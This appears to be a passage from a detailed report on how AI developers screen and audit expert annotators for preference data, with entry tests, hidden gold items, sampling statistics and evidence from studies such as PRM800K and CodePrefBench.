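| None | 0.2% |
| A quarter | 5% |
| Half | 35% |
| Three-quarters | 86% |

The developer can watch for leaks by mixing a few new items into every test. If candidates do about equally well on old and new items at first, but later become faster and more accurate only on the old ones, the answers to the old items are probably circulating. The developer should then retire those items. Rejecting everyone who got them right would be unfair, because many will have worked out the answers themselves.

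Another problem is that the person who passes the test may not be the one who does the work. An account approved for well-paid projects is worth money to someone who couldn't get approved. Its owner might lend it to a friend, share the work and the pay, or sell it. It is unclear how often this happens among expert annotators. The substitute may be competent, but the developer has no evidence of that. Two labels that seem to come from different experts may also come from the same person.

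### What the defences cost and what they miss

No single measure deals with all of these problems. The costs in the table are rough judgments.

| Defence | Cost | Most useful against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised session in person | High: staff, a room and travel | AI use and impersonation during the test | Leaked answers and anything after hiring |
| Supervised session by video | Moderate: staff time | Casual AI use and impersonation | Help outside the camera's view |
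| Live explanation of an answer | Moderate: 15–20 minutes with an interviewer | Answers the candidate doesn't understand | People who have studied someone else's answer |
| Fresh private items | Moderate: regular writing and checking | Shared answers | AI use |
| Identity check | Low, but some people will object | Impersonation and duplicate accounts | AI use, and account sharing after the check |
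| Timing records | Very low | Answers that come implausibly fast | Anyone who cheats slowly |

Meeting candidates seems to work best. Ryan and colleagues reviewed the main ways of screening survey respondents, and video interviews were the only one they considered secure against both language models and survey farms. In one study they cite, respondents had already passed detailed fraud checks, but video calls showed that eight were ineligible, and only seven calls or referrals confirmed eligibility. In another, researchers interviewed eight programmers who had passed screening and could use only two of the interviews. These samples are very small, and AI that can follow a conversation may since have made video calls less secure. Meeting in person is safer for the most sensitive work.

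Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that interviews are impractical for a ten-minute survey, but interviewing is easier to justify for an annotator who may work for weeks. The developer can also limit supervision to people who have passed the unsupervised test. In the example with 100 candidates, if one weak candidate in four used AI, about 37 people would pass, 21 of them weak. The developer could invite all 37 to a supervised session of six new items, lasting about 15 minutes, and require four correct answers. This would keep 98% of the strong candidates and only 7% of the weak ones, so the share of weak candidates among those who pass would fall from 56% to about 8%.

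The unsupervised test is still useful because it saves the developer from supervising the 62 weak candidates who worked honestly and failed. If nearly every weak candidate used AI, the test would eliminate very few of them, and the developer might as well supervise everyone from the start. Telling candidates about the second stage in advance should discourage some of them from cheating in the first.

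An interviewer can also ask candidates to explain an answer they have just given. The questions can be modeled on those in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), in which participants built a small game, then had to recall parts of the code, explain what other parts were for and predict how the game would behave if the code changed. The study found that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding, which suggests that such questions can expose answers that candidates did not work out themselves.

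An interviewer who doesn't know the subject can't easily judge an explanation, but can ask follow-up questions whose answers are also checkable. If a candidate has written the longest-run function correctly, the interviewer can ask what it would return for "abbb" if line 8 restarted the count at 0, and run the altered program to confirm that the answer is 2. If a candidate has proved that *n* is divisible by 3 whenever *n*² is, the interviewer can ask whether the same holds for 4. It doesn't, because 2² is divisible by 4 but 2 is not.

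The whiteboard experiments suggest that some people who understand their answer will do badly when someone is watching. A developer can reduce the harm by giving candidates a few minutes alone with each question, asking several questions and not judging how fluently they speak.

Timing records need similar caution. If a developer flags any answer that is faster than 99% of honest answers to the same item, about 11% of honest candidates would get at least one flag over 12 items. One flag is very weak evidence of cheating, while eight out of twelve would justify asking the candidate about them. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), an experiment on AI-generated code, took a stricter approach and excluded anyone who left full-screen mode more than twice or for more than two seconds. That may be acceptable when a researcher only loses a data point, but in hiring, someone could lose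 a job because of a pop-up message.

Ryan and colleagues prefer to deal with fraud through recruitment. They advise researchers to invite people they already know to be programmers, or not to pay if the invitation is open to everyone. Annotation companies have to pay, but they can recruit through universities, professional societies and referrals from trusted experts. People with a reputation in a small field also have more to lose by cheating. But good candidates without the right connections may never get to take the test.

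For most projects, the developer can reasonably start with a short unsupervised test, then check the identity of those who pass and give them new items in a supervised session. The developer can later repeat a brief live check with some annotators, which would also reveal whether the same person is still using the account.

### Experts who work well with AI

A developer might not mind if an expert uses AI. Many mathematicians and programmers now use it in their work, and someone who can get reliable results from it may be more useful than someone who refuses to use it. An AI agent that ran tests judged code more accurately than people who only read it, so an expert with such an agent could plausibly do better than either. A ban also rewards people who break it without getting caught.

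The developer is paying annotators for judgments independent of a model's. If they pass on what a model thinks, the developer could have asked the model directly for far less money. The labels would also contain the model's mistakes, and if the annotators use the model that the developer is training, those mistakes go back into it. The mistakes are likely to fall on the closest pairs, where wrong labels did the most damage in Wu's experiments.

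Shared mistakes also make labels look more accurate than they are. If three experts judge each pair, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If two of them instead copy the verdicts of the same model, which is also right 90% of the time, the majority verdict is always the model's and is right only 90% of the time. The third expert agrees with the other two on 82% of the pairs and looks like the weakest of the three, so a developer who dismissed whoever disagreed most would dismiss the only one who wasn't copying.

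An expert who reviews a model's verdicts instead of copying them may improve on them, but not always. If the model is wrong on a share *e* of the items, and the expert corrects a share *h* of its errors but overturns a share *f* of its correct verdicts, their combined accuracy is:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *eh*

If a model is right 90% of the time, an expert who catches 44% of its errors improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than about 5% of its correct verdicts. The *EduPanel* reviewers caught 44% of errors but overturned 10% of correct verdicts. At those rates, the expert and the model together would be right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the model alone. The limit gets stricter as models improve. If the model were right 98% of the time, the same expert would have to overturn fewer than 1% of its correct verdicts.

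The rules should therefore depend on what the labels are for. When a developer needs independent judgments, annotators can still use calculators, algebra software and programs that run code, because they still have to decide for themselves which answer is better. If the developer also wants to know what experts can do with AI, it can ask annotators for a verdict, then show them the AI's analysis and record any change separately.

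The developer can directly test how well candidates review an AI's verdicts. In a supervised session, candidates could see checkable items, each with a model's verdict, and some of the verdicts would be wrong. The developer would separately count the wrong verdicts they correct and the right ones they overturn, so that nobody does well just by accepting every verdict.

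## Checking annotators during the work with hidden items

An entry test shows what candidates can do when they know they are being tested, but they may be less careful once they have the job. Projects that hire many annotators online therefore often keep testing them. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry quiz combined with hidden items as the main method of quality control on crowdsourcing platforms.

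AI researchers still use hidden items. For *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of image generators, annotators needed 85% on an entry exam, and each later task had a 10% chance of being one with a known answer. For *DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing among a model's answers when people disagree about which is best, about 10% of the items were checks. Some only tested attention, and the rest were gold items, which the researchers had labelled in advance. They excluded annotators who got more than about 20% of the gold items wrong, discarded the affected labels and reassigned the items.

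### Whether accuracy falls after hiring

In *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016) give two reasons to keep testing. Workers can become complacent, and some may be careful only until they think the testing has stopped.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied nine million image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy at describing images fell from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end, and accuracy on two other kinds of task changed by about one percentage point. On one of these, a worker's average accuracy over the first five tasks predicted their final accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

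These workers had little to gain from being careless, since checking one question and answer about an image took them about four seconds. An expert who should spend 15 minutes comparing two proofs can skim them in 3. At $20 per comparison, skimming raises the expert's pay from $80 an hour to $400.

Workers did get worse at a more laborious task, drawing a box around every face in a photograph. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) found that quality declined during the job among people who were never tested or were tested only at the start, but held steady among people who kept getting test items. This may be partly because weaker workers left, since many people in the tested groups quit after a few images.

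An annotator's accuracy can also appear to fall when it hasn't changed. Suppose an entry test has 12 items and a pass mark of 9. Candidates with a true accuracy of 70% who pass will have scored 81% on average, because only the lucky ones pass. Their later work will therefore look about 11 points worse than their test. Developers should compare an annotator's recent results with their first few batches of hidden items rather than with their entry score.

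### How OpenAI audited the annotators for PRM800K

OpenAI tested annotators before and during their work on PRM800K, its dataset of graded steps in mathematical solutions. Annotators read model-written solutions and labelled each step positive, neutral or negative (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). A positive step was correct and made progress, a neutral step was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and anything else was negative. In the main phase, annotators stopped at the first negative step.

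Before that phase, every annotator labelled 30 solutions in which researchers had already marked the steps that someone could reasonably call wrong. OpenAI admitted only people who agreed with these gold labels at least 75% of the time. If it counted agreement per solution, annotators needed to match at least 23 of the 30. Someone with a true agreement rate of 70% would then have a 28% chance of passing, and someone with a rate of 90% would have a 99% chance.

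The main phase had ten rounds. In each round, OpenAI randomly mixed another 10 to 20 problems that researchers had already labeled into the annotators' work. It removed annotators whose quality slipped too far and used the results to prepare teaching material on common mistakes. Lightman and colleagues don't report how many annotators were removed, so it is hard to tell how much the audit improved the data.

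Researchers wrote the gold labels, so the audit measured how often annotators agreed with the researchers. In a field the researchers don't know, they would need a checker to supply the labels, and a checker could have supplied only some of the labels in this audit.

OpenAI had already used answer matching to choose which solutions to show annotators. It mostly chose solutions that its reward model rated highly but that had wrong final answers, and only 13% of the solutions in the main phase had correct ones. A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains a mistake somewhere, but the annotators had to find it. They could also see the correct final answer, so a hidden item that only required them to judge whether a solution was right would have tested almost nothing.

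Algebra software could have located some of the mistakes. In one problem from the paper, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, *x*, and the fraction equals 2/5. A model might correctly write 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) and then wrongly write 5*x* = 6*x* − 7. Software can show that the second equation doesn't follow, because 2(3*x* − 7) is 6*x* − 14. But it can't confirm that the denominator is 3*x* − 7, since that step translates an English sentence into algebra. It also can't check whether a correct step makes progress. To avoid relying on researchers' opinions, a developer would have to pick solutions in which the first mistake is a calculation error and the earlier steps are indisputable.

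### The square-root rule

Every hidden item takes up time that an annotator could have spent on a label the developer needs. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how to balance the two when people estimate quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each person has a constant bias, such as always guessing too low. The developer measures the bias on the hidden items, subtracts it from the person's other answers, and averages the corrected answers of several people. If each person answers *ℓ* items and *k* of them are hidden, the expected squared error is proportional to:

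(1 + 1/*k*) / (*ℓ* − *k*)

The error is lowest when the number of hidden items, *k*, is close to √*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the number of items the annotator labels. Someone who labels 400 items should therefore get about 20 hidden ones. A very small *k* gives the developer a poor measure of the annotator's bias, while a very large one leaves few answers for the real work.

The exact number of hidden items matters little. Using 40 instead of 20 raises the expected error by only 3%, and using 10 raises it by 2%. The best number also depends on how annotators differ. If they have no bias but some are more erratic than others, it is about √(2*ℓ*), or 28. If they also differ in bias, it is about √(3*ℓ*), or 35.

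All these versions assume that the developer scores people only on the hidden items. A developer who also compares annotators' answers on the other items can use fewer hidden items, provided the statistical model is right. In a simulation where the model was wrong, results were best when almost half of the items were hidden items. On real data, the square-root rule gave close to the best number of hidden items for predictions of American football results, but too few for estimates of the prices of household goods.

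Preference comparisons don't fit the model well. Annotators pick one of two answers instead of estimating a quantity, often only one person labels each pair, and an annotator's accuracy may change from week to week. The rule is also designed to make the combined answers as accurate as possible, not to detect when one annotator has got worse, which takes more data.

### Adding up results over several batches

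If an annotator's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of their score on *n* hidden items is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If an annotator's accuracy is 85%, their score on 20 hidden items has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A drop in accuracy to 75% is only slightly larger than this ordinary variation in a single score. The table shows what happens if the developer flags anyone who gets more than 20% of the hidden items wrong, as in *DARC*.

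| Hidden items | Standard error at 85% accuracy | Chance of flagging someone at 85% | Chance of flagging someone at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 points | 17% | 59% |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 7% | 85% |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 2% | 94% |

Judging every batch of 20 separately would be unfair to good annotators. Someone who stayed at 85% accuracy throughout would have an 84% chance of failing at least one of ten batches. Removing a good annotator by mistake is expensive because, as Jin and colleagues note, projects typically discard all of a removed worker's answers and have other people redo the items.

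Stricter rules exclude accurate annotators even more often. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* describes blocking annotators for wrong answers to test items and limiting them to 200 tasks a day, which meant about 20 test items. If one mistake was enough for a block, an annotator with 95% accuracy would have had a 64% chance of losing access on a full day.

Combining batches is better, but a running total responds slowly when accuracy changes. If an annotator is 85% accurate for ten batches and then 75% accurate for five, their overall score is still about 82%. Their score on the last 100 hidden items is about 75%, so the developer should use a moving window of recent items. Hata and colleagues did this in an experiment, rating each worker on the last 30.

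Even so, detection takes a long time when the work is slow. With 20 hidden items in every 400, an annotator has to complete 2,000 items to produce 100 results. At ten minutes per comparison, that takes 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. If their accuracy fell by ten points at the start, they will have added about 190 extra wrong labels over those 2,000 items. Doubling the share of hidden items halves the wait and reduces the extra wrong labels to about 90. The square-root rule is therefore best treated as a minimum for an audit.

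A developer can also vary the share of test items from person to person. Bragg and colleagues report that most projects use a fixed share of 10% to 30%, usually without working out why. They built a program that decides after each answer whether to give a worker a test item, give them real work or replace them. The developer sets a target accuracy, which determines how the program weighs right answers against wrong ones. For a target of 90%, a wrong answer subtracts nine times as much as a right one adds, so only workers who are more than 90% accurate are worth keeping.

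In trials with Mechanical Turk workers, the program scored up to 111% higher on this scale than the usual fixed policies. It had to estimate from the data how many workers were skilled and how often they lapsed. A project with a dozen experts could not do this reliably, but it can apply the same general idea by testing new annotators often and established ones less.

The developer should also test flagged annotators further before dismissing them. Suppose anyone who fails a batch of 20 hidden items gets another 40, and the developer applies the same limit of 20% wrong to those. The chance of removing an annotator who is 85% accurate falls from 17% to about 2% per batch. The chance of removing one who is 75% accurate also falls, from 59% to about 41%, but the developer has more chances to catch them in later batches.

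### When pay depends on the hidden items

The calculations so far assume that annotators don't adjust their work to the audit. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens if they do. In its model, a company pays a basic wage, plus a bonus if the annotator does well enough on *n* hidden items. The annotator chooses how much effort to put in, and the company sees only the results.

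Suppose the bonus is $100 for getting at least 80% of the hidden items right. The annotator can work at 90% accuracy, or ease off to 85% and save effort worth $10. With 20 hidden items, easing off lowers the chance of a bonus from 96% to 83%. The expected loss is about $13, so the annotator stays careful. With 100 hidden items, easing off lowers the chance only from 99.9% to 93%. The expected loss is less than $7, so the annotator gains by easing off. The longer test is more accurate, but it makes the bonus safer for someone working a little above the pass mark.

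The developer can raise the mark, but annotators can still ease off by a smaller amount. To keep them at 90%, the developer has to move the mark closer to 90% as the number of items grows. Even a careful annotator will then sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the developer has to pay more to compensate.

This greatly reduces the benefit of adding items. If annotators always worked at the same level, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially as *n* grew. For someone who always works at 90% and faces a mark of 80%, going from 25 to 100 items cuts the chance of failing from 3.3% to 0.08%, a factor of about 40. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when annotators choose their effort strategically, no bonus scheme that keeps them at the desired level can guarantee a variance that shrinks faster than:

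1 / √(*n* log *n*)

At this rate, going from 25 to 100 items cuts the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

The theory assumes that annotators know how the test works and adjust their effort precisely, but the crowd workers in one experiment did not adjust theirs this way. Hata and colleagues had 1,134 people judge descriptions of images and generally rejected work from anyone whose rating on recent hidden items fell below a threshold, which was 70% for some people and 96% for others. Among those who could see both their rating and the threshold, the average rating was 93.6% with the low threshold and 95.2% with the high one, and the researchers found no significant effect of the threshold on accuracy. People with the low threshold could have been much less careful without losing any pay.

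The strict threshold mainly affected who kept working. Of the 267 people who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it. But each task was quick and easy, so these workers again had little to gain by putting in less effort. Experts making slow comparisons have more to gain that way, so the theory may describe them better.

### Making hidden items look like ordinary work

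Liu, Cai and colleagues draw two criteria for hidden items from their analysis. The answers should be certain, because a wrong answer doesn't show carelessness if thoughtful people split evenly over a pair. The items should also match the ordinary work in form and range of subjects, so that annotators treat them the same way. An experiment by the same group supports the second criterion. They recommend a few tens of items, or up to a hundred.

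One suggested way to find hidden items is to take the pairs a reward model is most confident about from the ordinary work, then have experts check them. On most of the six public datasets tested, a reward model's choices matched the human labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

This method tends to select easy pairs, so it should catch an annotator who has stopped reading the answers, but it may miss one who reads them and no longer thinks hard about the difficult cases. Wrong labels on those difficult cases did the most damage in Wu's experiments.

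Items with a mechanical check can be hard and still have a certain answer, but they often look different from the rest of the work. If annotators usually compare explanations of research-level proofs, a pair of solutions that each end in a number will stand out. Someone who is careful only with those pairs might get 95% of them right and 70% of everything else, and the developer would see only the 95%.

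Programming offers the best chance of making hidden items look like ordinary work. If annotators normally compare programs written for real requests, the developer can pick a request, write tests for it and find two programs that both look correct, one of which fails on an unusual input. Nothing in the pair shows that tests exist. In mathematics, the developer can use proofs whose mistake is a false general claim. A computer can confirm a counterexample, such as 9 in the faulty proof about prime factors, while the annotator sees an ordinary proof.

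The developer can also add ordinary items that look checkable, so that the tests are harder to spot. If only 5% of the items look checkable and all of them are tests, an annotator can work carefully on those and skim the rest. If the share is 40%, an annotator who does this still does a large part of the job properly. However well the tests are hidden, they can't check an annotator's choice between two correct programs or two valid proofs.

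### When annotators share what they have seen

Annotators can also recognise hidden items because a project has a limited number of items with known answers, so the same ones recur. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) used data from a real crowdsourcing platform to show that workers who cooperate can identify likely test items. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers who recognise these items may give them extra attention, which makes the items useless as a check.

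Projects vary greatly in how often they reuse test items. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, about 2,000 test images made up 2% of the dataset but 10% of the tasks, so annotators saw each one roughly five times as often as an ordinary image. Hata and colleagues made 11,290 test items and used each about three times on average. OpenAI chose new problems for each round of PRM800K, which also limits how long a leaked item stays useful.

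Annotators' ability to recognize test items may do less harm than it seems. In a later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini found that workers who knew which items were probably tests spent more time on them but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. Counting on this with experts would be risky, because they can save far more time by neglecting the other items. Even if nobody neglects anything, extra care on the test items makes the scores too high.

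### Telling annotators afterwards which items were tests

Some researchers also use test items to teach, which gives up part of the secrecy. Hettiachchi and colleagues call these items visible gold. Workers in their experiment didn't know in advance which images were tests, but after submitting one, they saw the correct boxes next to their own and a list of their errors.

The researchers scored how closely the workers' boxes overlapped with the correct ones, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a missed face. The average was 73.7 without test items and 75.5 when workers regularly saw one test image for every four ordinary ones. Changing the pay or the division of work did not help. For example, paying in proportion to the number of faces gave 69.1, and paying mostly through a bonus afterwards gave 59.5.

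An improved version raised the average to 79.3. It tested workers often at first and less often later, so someone who labelled 100 images would see about 11 tests instead of 20. Workers could see their running score, earned bonuses for good work and lost access if they failed three tests in a row and their average was low enough. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from blocking the weakest workers.

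The experiment also didn't compare visible gold with hidden gold, because the group without visible gold had no test items. Some of the improvement might have come from testing alone. Errors in drawing boxes are easier to correct than errors in judgment. A worker can see at once that a box is too wide, but an expert who is shown a missed gap in a proof may learn little that applies to the next proof.

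For expert work, the main drawback of revealing test items is that they become easier to share, so the developer needs a steady supply of new ones. The main benefit may be that experts can object to the answer key. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that workers can report a faulty key only if they see it.

A developer can reveal a few of the hidden items to teach annotators the project's rules and find errors in the answer key, while keeping the rest secret and using scores on those to decide who stays. Another option is teaching material on common mistakes, like OpenAI's, which can explain an error without showing annotators which item exposed it.

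## How well scores on checkable items predict judgment on open-ended answers

No published study appears to have tested experts on checkable items and then measured how well the same people compared open-ended answers. A developer who wants to know how well an entry test predicts this skill has to extrapolate from studies of other tasks, other people or both.

The benefit of screening depends on how strongly test scores predict accuracy on open-ended pairs. Suppose applicants' accuracy on these pairs averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the developer hires the third of them with the highest test scores. If test scores and accuracy are normally distributed and their correlation is 0.5, the people hired will average about 79%. If the correlation is 0.2, they will average about 77%, only slightly better than the 75% expected from hiring at random.

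Liu, Nguyen and colleagues came close to measuring how well scores on checkable items predict judgment on open-ended ones when they built CodePrefBench. They had 18 programmers compare pairs of programs for which a machine could identify the better one, and had the same team compare other pairs by choosing the program they would rather use. But they report the programmers' accuracy only for majorities of three, so readers can't compare how each individual did on the two kinds of pairs. The open-ended pairs also had no independent label. The researchers kept a pair only if its three annotators did not contradict each other, which left 145 pairs from 309 programming tasks, and they treated the annotators' shared choice as the correct answer.

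### Three parts of an open-ended comparison

Suppose a beginner asks for the longest-run function and an explanation of how it works. Two models write programs that pass every test. The first writes a plain ten-line loop and explains it clearly, but wrongly adds that the function treats "a" and "A" as the same character. The second writes a single dense line of code with a short, accurate explanation.

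To compare these answers well, an annotator has to make the effort to read both explanations to the end, and has to spot the false statement and weigh it against the clarity of the loop. Even then, sensible programmers could disagree about which answer would help a beginner more.

An annotator can be good at spotting errors but poor at judging whether an answer is clear and useful. A programmer who quickly notices a false statement may not know what confuses beginners. An experienced teacher may know this but skim answers at the end of a long day. Checkable items might therefore predict an annotator's skill at spotting errors, or their effort, without predicting how they weigh clarity and usefulness.

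### Predicting some comparisons from others

The closest match in form is an experiment in which Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their hidden items on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person picked the safer answer in nine pairs of chatbot answers, many of them to requests for help with something harmful. Two of the nine pairs were gold items, and participants earned a bonus if they got both right. Participants knew that the bonus depended on a check that looked much like the other questions.

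Half the participants saw the two gold items presented like any other pair. Those in this group who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. Results on two items therefore helped predict accuracy on the rest, although the gap was less than one pair out of seven.

These participants were not hired as experts, and no checker supplied the correct answers. The researchers chose the two gold pairs because a reward model was more than 99.99% certain which answer was safer. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers kept only pairs on which a reward model strongly agreed with the existing human label. The experiment therefore shows that people who do well on some easy comparisons also do well on others, but not how they would judge pairs where the better answer is less clear.

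The other half of the experiment suggests that the gold items mainly measured attention. Participants in that half saw the same two gold pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, so anyone who read the question could get it right without knowing anything about safety. Those who got both right still did better on the other pairs, with 90.3% correct compared with 83.3% for the rest. This 7-point gap is more than half the size of the 11-point gap with the realistic items.

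Liu, Cai and colleagues see the larger gap as evidence that realistic items are better at identifying good annotators. That is plausible, but there were only 45 people in each half and seven pairs per person. The difference between the two gaps is about 4 points, with a standard error of at least 5, so it could easily be chance.

### The same programmers on correctness, speed and security

In CodePrefBench, the same 18 programmers judged which program in a pair was correct, which was faster or which was more secure. Nearly all of them had more than two years' experience. The right answers came from test suites, counts of the instructions the processor carried out, and software that scans code for known security flaws.

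Majorities of three programmers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. At first sight, they judged security barely better than someone tossing a coin. But a pair counted as half right if the programmers called it a tie, and they called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. Those ties contributed 37 of the 59.7 points. Separating them out gives a different picture:

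| Quality | Right | Tie | Wrong | Score with half credit | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% | 87% |

When the programmers picked one program as more secure, they were usually right, but they mostly saw no difference, or none that they thought mattered. Some of those ties may have been reasonable, since a scanner can flag code that nobody could exploit in practice. When judging efficiency, they usually saw a difference, but they picked the slower program in a fifth of all pairs.

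Testing for correctness would not have revealed either problem, and neither would asking the programmers how confident they were. None reported low confidence in any of the three qualities, and they reported very high confidence more often for security than for efficiency.

However, a correctness test could still pick the right people even if average accuracy falls on other criteria. If every programmer did ten points worse on efficiency than on correctness, their ranking would stay the same, so the test would still identify the best judges. The developer would only be wrong to assume that someone who gets 85% on correctness will get 85% on everything else.

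The annotators in this experiment also knew which quality to judge. In an open-ended comparison, they would have to think of security themselves. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of removing this guidance on two AI models they had trained to compare code. When the prompt no longer named the quality to look for, the models' accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and from 91.8% to 73.9%. The researchers did not try this with people.

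The paper gives each AI model's scores as a judge on both checkable and open-ended pairs, but it doesn't give both scores for individual people. For the 14 models that the researchers tested without further training, the correlation between accuracy on correctness and agreement with the programmers' open-ended choices works out at about 0.70. Leaving out the four smallest models hardly changes it.

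This is encouraging, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.9. The weakest of the 14 models did no better than chance on correctness, and a company would hope to have fewer applicants that weak. The open-ended set also left out pairs on which the programmers had contradicted each other, and these are the pairs where weighing competing considerations matters most.

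### Faults behind a correct answer

Annotators who agree about obvious mistakes may still disagree about subtle ones, even after passing an entry test. Uesato and colleagues used annotators who had passed DeepMind's test. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.915 when finding the first wrong step, but only 0.34 when judging whether solutions with correct final answers were sound.

The formula for kappa helps to explain the low figure:

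κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators agreed on 87% of the solutions with correct answers, but most of these solutions were sound, so two people who approved nearly everything would also agree on most of them. A kappa of 0.34 implies that chance agreement was about 80%, so the annotators exceeded chance by about 7 points out of a possible 20.

In the paper, at least one of the two annotators objected to 31.7% of the solutions from the model with the most faulty reasoning, but both objected to only 7.9%. For the model with the least faulty reasoning, at least one objected to 6.8% of the solutions, and both objected to none.

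The two kappas are not strictly comparable, for several reasons:

- Kappa depends on how common faults are. If each annotator had objected to half the solutions, the same 87% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.74.
- Annotators looking for the first wrong step had several steps to choose from, so they would rarely have agreed by chance.
- The higher figure comes from problems that the model usually got wrong, where mistakes tend to be plain.
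- The researchers calculated the higher figure after removing four annotators for poor agreement on the same solutions. They expect this to have raised it only slightly.

Low agreement also doesn't show which annotator was right, and one of the two may have been an excellent judge of subtle faults. Sometimes the dispute wasn't about mathematics. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator rejected a solution because it had a blank step before the final answer, but the researchers would have accepted it.

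Even with these reservations, the result is a reason to doubt entry tests that contain only obvious mistakes. When experts compare open-ended answers, both answers often reach an acceptable conclusion, and any faults are in the reasoning. A test is more likely to predict how well experts do this work if some of its flawed solutions also end in the right number, as long as the flaws are beyond reasonable dispute.

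### What essay graders' entry tests predict

Companies that run school and university exams hire many people to grade writing. They first test applicants on responses that experts have already graded. The answer key is therefore expert opinion, as in Meta's tests, but these companies also have long records of how graders performed after passing.

Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, had 45 graders score 75 essays and then another 100, all from the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. Graders who were more accurate on the first set were also more accurate on the second. Longer entry tests predicted later accuracy better, but even a ten-essay test had a reasonable correlation with it and put 87% of the graders on the same side of the pass mark as the full 75 essays did.

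The 87% measures agreement between a short test and a longer one, so it doesn't show how well the short test predicts later grading. It also depends on how many people pass. If 80% of the graders passed the long test, a short test that passed everyone would agree with it 80% of the time.

Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, followed 1,329 graders on the job as they scored short written answers by American schoolchildren from 0 to 2. To qualify, graders had to match experts' scores on at least 7 of 10 responses in one of two attempts. Hidden items that experts had also scored made up 5% of the work and produced 644,670 scores for comparison.

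Graders who did better on the qualifying test were slightly more accurate later. The average error was about 0.16 points, equivalent to being one point off on roughly one answer in six or seven. Each extra percentage point on the qualifying test reduced this error by less than 0.001 points, so the average error of a grader with a perfect score would be less than 0.03 points smaller than that of one who had only just passed. Graders who had been two points off on any response while qualifying had an average error 0.02 points larger. Experience, education and current work as a teacher made no difference.

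Palermo attributes only about 3% of the variation in the accuracy of single scores to differences between graders, and suggests that companies would gain more from handling difficult responses better than from selecting graders more carefully. But most of the luck in single scores evens out over hundreds of them, and the same estimates imply that graders' average errors had a standard deviation of about 0.06 points. A grader one standard deviation better than average would have an average error of about 0.10 points, compared with 0.23 for a grader one standard deviation worse. That difference is large enough that a developer would want to predict it, but the ten-item test predicted little of it.

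The study may make the test look less useful than it was, because people who failed it never did any grading. If a test removes most of the people who can't do the work, scores among those who remain will predict little about how well they do it. Ten responses are also too few to measure anyone precisely.

A good score seems to remain informative for at least a few days. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied 46 experienced graders, who each scored up to 630 essays. The benefit of a calibration session, in which graders practise on essays with known scores, lasted at least three days of grading, so companies may not need to repeat it daily. Graders' accuracy may also have depended on which of two types of essay question they were grading.

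All these graders took a test that closely resembled their job. A test of checkable items differs more from the job of comparing open-ended answers, so it probably predicts performance less well. But a mechanical check can provide a more reliable answer key than a panel of experts, and a developer can use more than ten items.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Governments and companies sometimes ask a panel of experts to estimate quantities that can't be determined from existing data. Like a developer working with annotators, they want to rely on the best judges but can't check the answers they care about. In Cooke's classical model, the experts also answer questions from their field whose true values the researchers know or will soon learn.

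The experts give ranges instead of single numbers, and the researchers score these in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall inside the ranges as often as they should. If seven out of ten true values lie outside an expert's 90% ranges, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since ranges that each had a 90% chance of containing the true value would miss seven or more out of ten only about once in 110,000 times. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can always be right by giving enormous ones. The researchers multiply the two scores to set the expert's weight on the questions without known answers, and experts whose statistical accuracy is too low get no weight.

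In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 projects that had used the classical model since 2006. The projects' panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 questions with known answers. The weighted combination of experts scored higher than a simple average of all the experts in 32 projects.

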